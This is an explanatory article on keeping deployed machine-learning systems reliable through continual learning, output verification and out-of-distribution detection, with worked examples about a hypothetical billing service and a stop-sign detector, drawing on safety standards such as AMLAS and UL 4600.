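# Building AI systems that keep learning, check their outputs and handle unfamiliar inputs

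## What the three requirements are and why they depend on one another

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by hand. At its centre is a model, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, determine its output for each input. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs on the examples are close to the right ones. A language model, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, trains first on an enormous body of text and then goes through further rounds of correction, some of them based on people's ratings of its answers. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model to handle real requests. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, points out that users easily overlook the freezing, since praising a chatbot for a good answer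 doesn't change its weights. The chatbot's apparent memory is a separate store of notes that the surrounding software can fetch when needed.

There are good reasons to freeze a model after training. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be abusive, and well-meaning ones would probably weaken what it originally learned. But a frozen model works best when the world doesn't change. *Prospective Learning*, a 2022 paper, uses the term "retrospective learning" for the case where the future is just like the past, which is where machine learning has been so successful.

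A deployed model can fail because the world has changed since its training ended, for example when prices have risen, products have disappeared or new laws have come into force. It can also fail on inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. And because a language model words mistakes as fluently as facts, some of its outputs are wrong without any outward sign.

A system that has to stay useful for years must therefore improve from use, catch its own wrong outputs and cope with novel inputs. Improving from use is usually called continual learning, which means getting better from a sequence of experience while keeping earlier abilities. Catching wrong outputs requires a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as running an automatic test on a piece of code or asking a second model or a person to check it. Novel inputs are those outside the system's training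 distribution, which is the range and relative frequency of cases from which its training data came. The research literature calls these inputs "out-of-distribution". Coping with them requires an input detector, which flags them, and a fallback, which is what the system does instead of its normal action, such as asking a question, referring the case to a person or refusing.

The training distribution differs from the operating domain, which is the specified set of conditions in which the makers permit the system to work. For example, a car may be permitted to drive itself only on motorways, by day, in good weather. Fog takes the car outside its operating domain. A type of vehicle missing from its training data is a novel input even on a sunny motorway, well inside that domain.

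### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. If x is the input and y the right answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

When the inputs change, their distribution, P(x), shifts, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. A stop sign half covered in snow is still a stop sign, but a picture of it looks little like the clear photographs in the training set. The National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also uses stop signs in harsh conditions as an example.

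With changed class frequencies, P(y) moves and P(x|y) stays put. A symptom checker trained on winter patients has good reason to read a sneeze as a cold. In May the same sneeze is more often hay fever, though each illness looks just as it did before. The damage can be larger than one would guess, because learning tends to buy a low average error by doing worse on rare cases. Suppose a model errs on 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. If the rare cases go from 1% of the traffic to 20%, the overall error rate climbs from about 2.3% to 7.6%, with the model itself unchanged. The National Academies describe this happening to medical imaging systems that train on a university hospital's patients and then go to work in a hospital that serves, say, veterans or a rural area. (Real moves of that sort usually change the inputs too.)

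The relation between input and answer, P(y|x), can itself change. When the price of a stamp goes up, the question "What does a stamp cost?" stays the same but its correct answer changes. This kind of shift is the most troublesome because a detector that looks only at inputs cannot pick it up, and because the old training data are now wrong rather than merely incomplete. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, the record of a research seminar held in October 2025, summarises a talk in which Martin Mundt made a related point. Working with a dataset of books that spans 250 years, he argued that adding knowledge without losing any is the wrong ideal, since some knowledge goes out of date and the model has to revise it. In his view, current tools do not handle this adequately.

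Drift is shift that develops over time in a running system. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) provides an example, using maintenance data from the manufacturer Bosch that cover 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in service, and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep and retrain on all of it. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with baselines that included plain further training on the new data and a separate model for each configuration. The result covers only one company and one task, but the comparison used real data and baselines an engineer might well have chosen.

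### Learning as an update, and the dispute over how hard it is

*Continual Learning Exam* needs a word of introduction, because its notation is handy for everything that follows. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a test of whether language-model agents get better with practice, and it describes learning from use in one general form, here slightly simplified:

(θ', s') = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the weights. s is the persistent state: whatever the system retains between tasks outside its weights, such as notes, stored cases and skills. e is experience, the record of what the system received and did, what its tools returned, and any feedback it got. U is the update procedure, and the primes mark the values after the update. Retraining on last month's requests changes θ. Saving a note that a customer wants her invoices by post changes s. A method can do both.

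In an agent with frozen weights, the formula reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s'). The model is the same on Friday as on Monday, and only the notes in s have changed. Before each task, the agent's harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its actions) picks relevant items from s and puts them into the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. Deleting the week's notes would restore Monday's agent. The formula also doesn't require the record e to be true. If e contains a wrong answer marked as right, U will add it to the weights or the notes like any other item.

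Much of the 2025 argument about continual learning was over whether changing s is enough. Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Summaries can also leave out important information. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the session summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that he was right to emphasise continual learning. Sutskever argued that people know much less than these models and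 rely on learning as they go, and that the models generalise far worse than people. He thought the problem could be solved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He said that models already learn within a context while their weights stay fixed, and that contexts can grow much longer. He added that there was perhaps some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two, and that most of the economic value would come without one.

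I think the main question is whether reading counts as learning. Patel objected that programming is a special case, since the code holds in writing much of what a new colleague would take months to pick up. Amodei thought the same fact supported his view, because the model gets what it needs by reading the code. His answer seems right for work whose know-how is written down, but it is much less clear that it applies to a video editor's sense of what an audience likes.

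As of late 2026, little evidence supports Douglas's forecast. *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 professional tasks of five levels each, where an agent must pass one level to unlock the next and later levels build on earlier work. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. All the agents had frozen weights, so the result doesn't cover methods that change θ. The completion rate also mixes the ability to learn with the ability to do the work, since an agent that lacks the skill to pass level two loses levels three to five as well.

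### The outer loop

The National Academies came to continual learning from safety engineering, and their argument does not depend on anyone's forecast. Many systems work in what the committee calls an open world, where new kinds of object, vehicle or disease will turn up even inside the operating domain. The training data in effect specify what a learned component should do, and no one can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Nor can engineers establish before deployment that their input detector will notice whatever comes, because the novelties they test it on may not resemble the future ones. It follows that some of the work has to happen after deployment, in an "outer loop" around the system's normal operation. Suppose a new kind of delivery cart appears on the roads where a self-driving car works. With the committee's remarks on caution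 and verification put in their places, the loop runs like this:

1. The input detector flags the cart as unlike any known vehicle.
2. The fallback takes over. The car slows down, gathers more sensor readings and leaves a wide margin.
3. A store keeps the recordings, and engineers work out what the thing is and how it moves.
4. They collect examples for training and, separately, examples for verification. The committee wants an independent team for the latter.
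5. The engineers retrain the perception model.
6. They adapt the parts that depend on it, such as the route planner, which has to know how carts behave.
7. They verify the whole system again on old situations and new ones. The detector needs this as much as the model does, since carts should no longer set it off.
8. They release the new version, and the detector goes back to watching.

The committee based this argument on engineering reasoning and did not test systems with and without such a loop. According to the National Academies' summary, it wrote about cars, robots and power grids and set chatbots aside. A language model trained on a large part of the internet surely encounters fewer strange inputs, but its training data can't include a price that a company sets after the model is frozen. The model therefore still needs a loop, although adding a document to s may be enough in place of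 retraining.

The argument leaves open how fast the loop must run and how much of it must be automated. Companies already sell parts of it. Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, whose customers connect an open model to their work applications, collect data on its performance and retrain it on the results, with people keeping control of the process. Retraining is the expensive step. Kanan and colleagues call the prevailing practice of retraining from scratch unsustainable and warn that cheaper adaptation often causes forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. They see promise in learning quickly through the context and periodically moving what proves useful into the weights.

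Continual learning complicates verification because test results describe only the version of the model that was tested. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that does not change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that once models learn after deployment, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

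### A billing service

A hypothetical example shows how the requirements depend on one another. A company uses a service built on a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills. Most of the 10,000 requests it gets each day are of familiar kinds, but a few are new, such as questions about a tariff the company introduced last month.

| Requests | Per day | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly |
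|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,800 | 9,100 | 700 |
| Novel | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 800 |

The service gets half of the novel requests wrong and only about 7% of the familiar ones, but familiar requests are so much more common that they account for 700 of the 800 wrong answers each day. A perfect input detector that sent every novel request to a member of staff would therefore prevent only 100 wrong answers a day. It would also hand over 100 requests that the service would have got right. Catching the other 700 wrong answers requires checking the answers themselves, and verifiers also make errors.

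If the service learns by storing each day's answers as examples, 8% of those examples will be wrong, as will half of those about the new tariff, where it most needs to learn. It therefore has to check answers before learning from them. The detector also helps, because it sends novel requests to staff, whose answers are much safer to learn from. If the service never learns, staff will have to handle those 200 requests a day indefinitely, and the number will grow as customers move to the new tariff.

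Finally, suppose an update teaches the service to answer all 200 novel requests correctly, which adds 100 correct answers a day. If the same update causes the service to get 100 of the 9,100 familiar requests it used to answer correctly wrong (1.1%), the company is back to 800 wrong answers a day.

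## Writing requirements that can be tested

The billing service answers 92% of its requests correctly, but requiring it to be "95% accurate" would not be enough. It could still give 500 wrong answers a day, including wrong answers to all 200 novel requests. Because the requirement doesn't specify test conditions, a version could also pass by scoring 95% on last year's requests, which include none about the new tariff. The requirement also treats refunding the wrong customer as no worse than muddling the definition of "standing charge", and it leaves out what the service should do when it is unsure.

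An accuracy of 95% is far too low for safety-critical systems. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97%, while engineers of safety-critical systems want error rates of one in a billion. Taken at face value, 95% accuracy means 50 million times too many errors, and 97% means 30 million times too many. The comparison is rough because accuracy figures usually describe one component on a test set, while the one-in-a-billion figure describes a whole system, which can be much more reliable than its parts. But Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, said that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case, and that difference remains however the figures are compared.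 In Finding 3-8, the committee likewise attributes the shortfall to statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

A billing service needs requirements that someone can test, even though it doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The procedure is to define the limits of the operating domain, list the scenarios within it, rank the harms, set an error limit for each scenario, specify the data and the fallback, and limit how much one update may change.

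### From the operating domain to an error limit

A condition excluded from the operating domain can still occur. UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, uses snow as an example. A manufacturer may exclude snow, but it must then argue that a car caught in unforecast snow can end its journey by stopping in its lane. It must also show that snow is rare enough in that area for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. Similarly, the billing company can exclude legal complaints, but customers will still send them, so it must show that the service recognises them and passes them on.

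The National Academies describe a catalogue that divides the whole domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. The catalogue also includes attacks that the system must withstand. No one can be sure of listing everything that happens on a public road, but a billing service's scenarios are easier to list. They include explaining a term, stating what a customer owes, comparing tariffs, paying a refund, and handling a customer who tries to talk the service into a refund he isn't owed.

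The next step is to rank the harms, which depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example that a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The National Academies define risk as harm multiplied by probability. Suppose a wrong explanation of a standing charge costs the company a £3 phone call and a mistaken refund costs it £200. At one error per 1,000 requests, the company loses £3 per 1,000 explanations and £200 per 1,000 refunds. To cut the refund loss to £3 per 1,000, it would have to limit errors to about one in 67,000. This understates the difference, because a model that misreads a refund rule will probably misread it for every customer who asks. The workshop report makes the same point about a fleet of cars that share a fault.

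A group at the University of York shows how to derive an error limit. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a car that must recognise stop signs:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance. This gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
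3. Work out how many video frames of a sign the car's decision software needs in order to respond, since the camera records each sign many times.
4. Work out from the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions how far away it must detect the sign.

The detector must therefore correctly locate a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A figure like 95% can be a good requirement when it is given with a distance, a kind of object and a reason. The group also limits false sightings to 1% per frame, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

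The example also shows how an unreliable component can serve in a reliable system. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The true chance would be much higher, because successive frames show the same fog and the same mud on the sign. Paterson and colleagues therefore add a second kind of requirement, for robustness, under which the detector must keep its score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction.

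### Specifying the data

The National Academies argue that training data take the place of a written specification in a learned component. The examples, rather than a written description, determine what a model will treat as a bear. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Its developers had in effect specified that bears come with snow. In Finding 3-4, the committee therefore calls for specifying a component by the amount of its training data and the "dimensions of variability" the data must cover.

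Engineers can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. The error often falls roughly as a power of that number:

error ≈ a · n^(−b)

Here n is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that engineers estimate by training on a few different amounts of data. Suppose a component errs on 8% of cases after 1,000 examples and on 4% after 4,000. The error rate halves whenever the data quadruple, so b is 0.5. Reaching a 1% error rate would then take 64,000 examples, and reaching 0.1% would take 6.4 million.

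The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape, but the curve may flatten because some errors come from wrong labels or from information missing in the input, and more examples of the same kind don't remove those. The committee treats the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. In this example, the last step requires a hundred times as much data, and checking the outputs may well be cheaper.

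Covering the dimensions of variability can be just as demanding. Paterson and colleagues list six features for the stop-sign detector, each with three or four levels, and require samples of every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations, so at 100 images each, that could mean more than 170,000 images of a single type of sign. In their worked example, the car was to drive in Britain but the available images came from Germany, so the developers had to remove irrelevant signs. They also had too few images of heavy rain and had to add synthetic ones.

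Dietterich complained to Frueh that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business. The billing company's old conversations are an example, with plenty about old tariffs and almost nothing about the new one. If the company buys its language model from someone else, it can't specify the original training data, but it can still specify the examples it uses to adapt the model, the documents the model reads and the tests the service must pass.

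A separate team should write and collect those tests. Developers who overlooked mid-month tariff changes when gathering training data will probably overlook them again when writing tests. Developers who can see the tests may also tune the model to pass them. Paterson and colleagues want testers to concentrate on realistic hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, so test data needn't be balanced as training data should be. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, add that tests should vary things that matter in use, such as the weather for a car, rather than the contrast of the image. The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently. Agreement between the teams is a good sign, although teams with the same background may overlook the same things.

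### An assumption that no one can check in advance

Independent testing doesn't solve the problem of novel inputs. The National Academies point out that collecting them is paradoxical, because an engineer who has examples of a novel input will usually want to train on them, and then it is no longer novel. The usual compromise is to keep some known novelties out of training and measure how many of them the input detector flags. Engineers can also draw a learning curve for the detector by training it on more and more known novelties. But they still can't be sure that future novelties will resemble the known ones.

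According to Finding 3-7, this doubt applies to learned components in general. Their validity depends on the assumption that "the training data exercises all important directions of variation" along which novel inputs and departures from the operating domain will arise, and nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

Suppose the billing team withholds questions about three old tariffs and finds that the detector flags 95% of them. Those tariffs differed from the rest in their names and prices. The new tariff charges by the hour of the day, and customers on it ask "Why is my bill higher this month?", as other customers do. The detector may flag very few of these questions, even though the team measured the 95% correctly. A requirement for novel inputs therefore needs both a test on known novelties and a check in operation that can reveal when the assumption that new inputs will resemble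 the tested ones has failed. The check in operation feeds the outer loop.

### Requirements for the billing service

The company sets its main limit at 1 wrong answer per 1,000 delivered. A delivered answer is one that reaches the customer without staff taking over. The service currently delivers all 10,000 of its answers, and 800 of them are wrong, which is 80 times the limit.

| Subject | Requirement |
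|---|---|
| Novel inputs | On novel requests that the developers have not seen, the input detector flags at least 90%. It flags at most 5% of familiar requests. Every week staff read a random sample of unflagged requests and look for new kinds. |
| Output checking | At most 1 in 1,000 delivered answers is wrong. Staff measure this by comparing a random sample of delivered answers with the billing records. |
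| Learning | The service learns only from answers that staff or the billing records have confirmed. On the anchor test set, each new version gets at least 999 in 1,000 of the requests right that the first version got right. |
| Fallback | When the detector flags a request or the verifier rejects an answer, the service passes the conversation to staff within a minute and changes nothing on the account. Staff receive at most 2,000 requests a day. |

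Without the limit on requests to staff, the service could avoid wrong answers by delivering no answers at all. The company compares every version with the first on a fixed set of requests, called the anchor test set, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. Staff have to correct the answers in this set when a price changes.

The main limit also determines how good the verifier must be. If the verifier worked alone and rejected no right answers, the service would deliver 9,200 right answers a day, and the verifier could let through at most 9 of the 800 wrong ones, or about 1%.

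This limit is strict enough for a question such as "What is a standing charge?", because a customer who gets a poor explanation can ask again and no money has moved. Refunds are different because they move money. If the company gets 100 refund requests a day, it will take nearly two years to see 67,000 of them, so it can't test a limit of one error in 67,000 by counting errors. A better approach is to restrict what the model can do. The model may propose a refund, but ordinary software pays it only if the records show two identical charges and the money goes back to the account it came from. Staff decide all other cases. Engineers can test those two rules by conventional methods, and the rules hold however the model behaves. Pappas told Frueh that every safety-critical use of machine learning needs filters and guardrails of this sort.

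### Assurance cases and models that change

Someone still has to show that the requirements and test results together justify accepting the system. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, or safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

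*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced York's method for building such a case. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and state the assumptions behind their claims. The current edition of UL 4600, from 2023, covers the whole vehicle, its maintenance and any infrastructure the vehicle relies on. UL says the standard's requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

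Neither AMLAS nor UL 4600 fits the billing service exactly. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say that language models are not their primary concern. The evidence that AMLAS works is still limited to an illustrative example and a handful of applications in medicine, cars and aerospace. UL 4600 does not cover whether a person can safely take over, which the billing service's fallback depends on.

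The larger difficulty is that an assurance case, like the test results in it, describes one version of a system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that an argument is valid under UL 4600 only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid. An update can make that evidence invalid. AMLAS deals with this by repeating its deployment stage after every update. Even converting a finished model to a lighter software library, which stores the weights less precisely, means running the verification tests again. Repeating this work is manageable for a few releases a year, but hardly for a service that learns every night. Paterson and colleagues leave continuous assurance to future work.

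UL 4600 accounts for change with indicators that the operator monitors after deployment to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the field look as expected (*ANSI/UL 4600 Basics*, 2020). Such monitoring can also show that the original list of harms was incomplete. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they discovered during deployment that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of it on its map of the tissue. This was a new hazard, so they had to revisit their hazard analysis.

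More recent proposals try to avoid rebuilding the whole case after each update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) bases part of the argument on comparing the new version with the previous one. If each comparison allows a small loss, the losses can add up, so the billing company compares every version with the first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an existing method, ReASSURE, that identifies which parts of a case an update affects, so that engineers can renew only the evidence for those parts. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a component that still meets its agreed interface may need only local checks, but the principles for deciding this still need to be developed.

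Testable requirements will be hard to apply to language models. If a company adds a note about a new tariff to a model's persistent state, the change looks local, but the model may read the note alongside a question about an old tariff and answer that question incorrectly. Until the company can rule this out, it has to run the whole anchor test set, even for a one-line note.

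## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An input detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in which score they use. Most were developed for classifiers, models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, because a classifier has no option for "none of these". One trained only on cats and dogs will label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. The billing service could use a classifier to sort requests by subject, so it could use these methods too.

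### How the scores work

A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If f_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, then

p(c|x) = e^(f_c(x)) / Σ_i e^(f_i(x))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value raises an alarm. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the baseline for later work. The probability can be misleading when taken at face value, since the paper's classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still worked fairly well, because a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of noise about 90% of the time. This measure is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and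 it is the chance that a familiar input ranks above a novel one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On text, a classifier trained on 15 newsgroups reached 75% against messages from five others, and one trained on 40 subjects of news stories reached 95% against stories on 12 others.

Converting logits into probabilities discards their overall level. Logits of 10 and 4 give the first class a probability of 99.75%, and so do logits of 4 and −2, since only the difference counts. The energy score keeps the level:

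E(x) = −log Σ_i e^(f_i(x))

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −4 in the second. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that was 100% confident about a familiar photograph and 99% confident about a picture of a house number, a kind of image it had not been trained on. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of novel images, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, the average share of novel images that also passed was 51% using confidence and 33% using energy.

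Distance scores use the model's features, the list of numbers in its last layer before the logits. The commonest is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the training examples through the model and record the features z of each.
2. Compute the average features μ_c of each class, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the features spread in each direction.
3. For a new input, compute D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), the squared distance to the nearest class.
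4. Raise an alarm when D(x) is large.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 in one with a standard deviation of 10. A nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption that each class forms a single, regularly shaped cluster. The system stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from a new input's features to, say, the tenth closest.

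An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. Their average prediction can be uncertain for two reasons:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

Suppose two ensemble members each assign probabilities to two classes, and uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits. If both predict 50/50, their average prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is again 50/50, but each member's own prediction has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. The hope is that members agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on other inputs.

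A density model estimates p(x), how probable an input is among the training inputs, without using their classes. The system flags an input as unfamiliar when p(x) is low. This method has a serious flaw, although it seems the most direct approach.

### Why a density model can rate a novel input as likely

If an input consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its probability density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r² is the sum of the squares. That sum is about 1,000 for an ordinary example, so the all-zero input has a density about e^500 times higher. Yet almost no training example resembles it. A plain grey image can score higher than real photographs for a similar reason.

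Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the flaw to Bayes' rule. The odds that an input is novel depend on a ratio:

odds(novel | x) ∝ p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates how probable an input is among familiar data, which is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between novel and familiar data. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones follow an equally wide curve around 2. The correct density model peaks at 0, so it rates −2 and 2 as equally novel, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 86%. A model with its peak far to the left fits the familiar data very badly but reaches 92%, because it rates inputs as more novel the further right they are. Li and colleagues found the same effect with features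 from an image model. When they degraded the density model's covariance matrix, it fit the training data less well but detected novel images better.

### Counting the alarms

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, found that several detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, gave many false alarms at a usable threshold, even where their AUROC was respectable for some kinds of anomaly.

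Researchers therefore also report an error rate at a fixed threshold, usually called FPR95, but they define it in two ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and reports the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. Image benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of novel inputs it also accepts. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector wrongly flags one in five normal inputs under the first definition, and misses one in five novel inputs under the second.

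Suppose the billing company's detector flags 5% of familiar requests and 80% of novel ones, which is an FPR95 of 20% in the image researchers' sense. On an ordinary day it produces these counts:

| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Novel | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

About one in four alarms is correct. If novel requests made up half the traffic, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare novel inputs are, so an engineer has to do this calculation separately for each application.

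The 40 novel requests the detector misses each day matter more than the false alarms. The service gets half of its novel requests wrong, so if the missed requests are as hard as the others, they would lead to about 20 wrong answers a day. The company's limit of 1 wrong answer per 1,000 delivered allows nine. The detector also falls short of the requirement to flag 90% of novel requests, but meeting it would still leave about ten wrong answers a day, which is over the limit even without errors on familiar requests.

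Lowering the threshold would catch more novel requests. If the detector then flagged 95% of novel requests and 15% of familiar ones, staff would receive 190 true alarms and 1,470 false ones a day. Staff can handle 2,000 requests a day, so this would leave room for only 340 rejected answers.

### Results on current benchmarks

Detection rates depend heavily on which novel inputs the testers choose. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a hard test from mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An earlier check of ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a valid class. Two annotators examined each of these independently, and a third joined them for disputes. They kept 655 that showed something they could name outside all 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric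 ray".

The group then tried 21 scores on each of eight classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best combination also accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. The results for one strong classifier, EVA02-L, show how much depends on the test:

| Novel images | Share accepted as familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
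| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that set, which no one can know before the novel inputs arrive. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the eight classifiers in the new test, but other scores did best on several older sets. The last two rows also show that AUROC can hide missed detections, since it is slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on IN1k-OOD even though far more novel images go undetected.

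The people who compiled ImageNet failed to filter out these 655 images, so they are harder to detect than the average unfamiliar image, and more than half are closely related to a known class. A street camera would encounter many easier cases. The billing company has less reason to discount the result, because a new tariff is closely related to the old ones.

In the same work, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a possible remedy for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. A developer can add names of things outside the list and flag an image when those names match it better. Across eight such models, the best scores without extra names accepted an average of 77.8% of novel images as known classes. That figure fell to 58.6% when a language model suggested 20 near relatives of each class, and to 13.8% when the true names of the novel objects were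 added. The models' features therefore held most of the necessary information, but the models lacked a good list of what might turn up. A billing team can write part of such a list, since it usually hears about new tariffs before customers do.

### What changes with language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so scores based on class probabilities don't apply directly. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a recipe given to a model trained to summarise news. Its method combines the features of individual tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) and improved detection in summarisation and translation.

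Comparing a request with the model's training data is harder, because the data are vast and the model's makers often don't disclose them. The billing company can't find out whether they included hourly tariffs. Knowing that wouldn't help much, since a model trained on a hundred pages about other companies' hourly tariffs may still lack this company's prices. A fluent answer doesn't show that the request was familiar either. For a deployed service, "novel" therefore has to mean unlike the task's own records, which here are the past requests for which staff or the billing records have confirmed an answer.

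One method compares two versions of a language model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a score based on the likelihood ratio between a pre-trained model and the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task's own examples. In logarithms:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

A common phrase such as "thank you for your help" is likely under both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, so it largely cancels out. Text that fine-tuning has made more likely resembles the task's records. Using the pre-trained model to represent "everything else" provides an estimate of the ratio that a single density model lacks. It is only an estimate because text from the internet at large is distributed differently from novel billing questions. The survey also covers an investigation of LLaMA models of several sizes, in which fine-tuning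 on familiar data could improve detection.

A language model can be accurate on its task and still be very poor at detecting unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2019, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. With thresholds that let 95% of those through, detection scores based on its uncertainty also let through more than 95% of examples from one other dataset and more than 92% from a second. A detector that raised alarms at random would let through 95%. The first dataset has the same task with different sentences, so BART may well have answered many of its examples correctly, and missing those would do little harm. The misses matter in the second dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a query. BART is small and old,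 and the test used it as a classifier, so the figures don't carry over to current models or agents.

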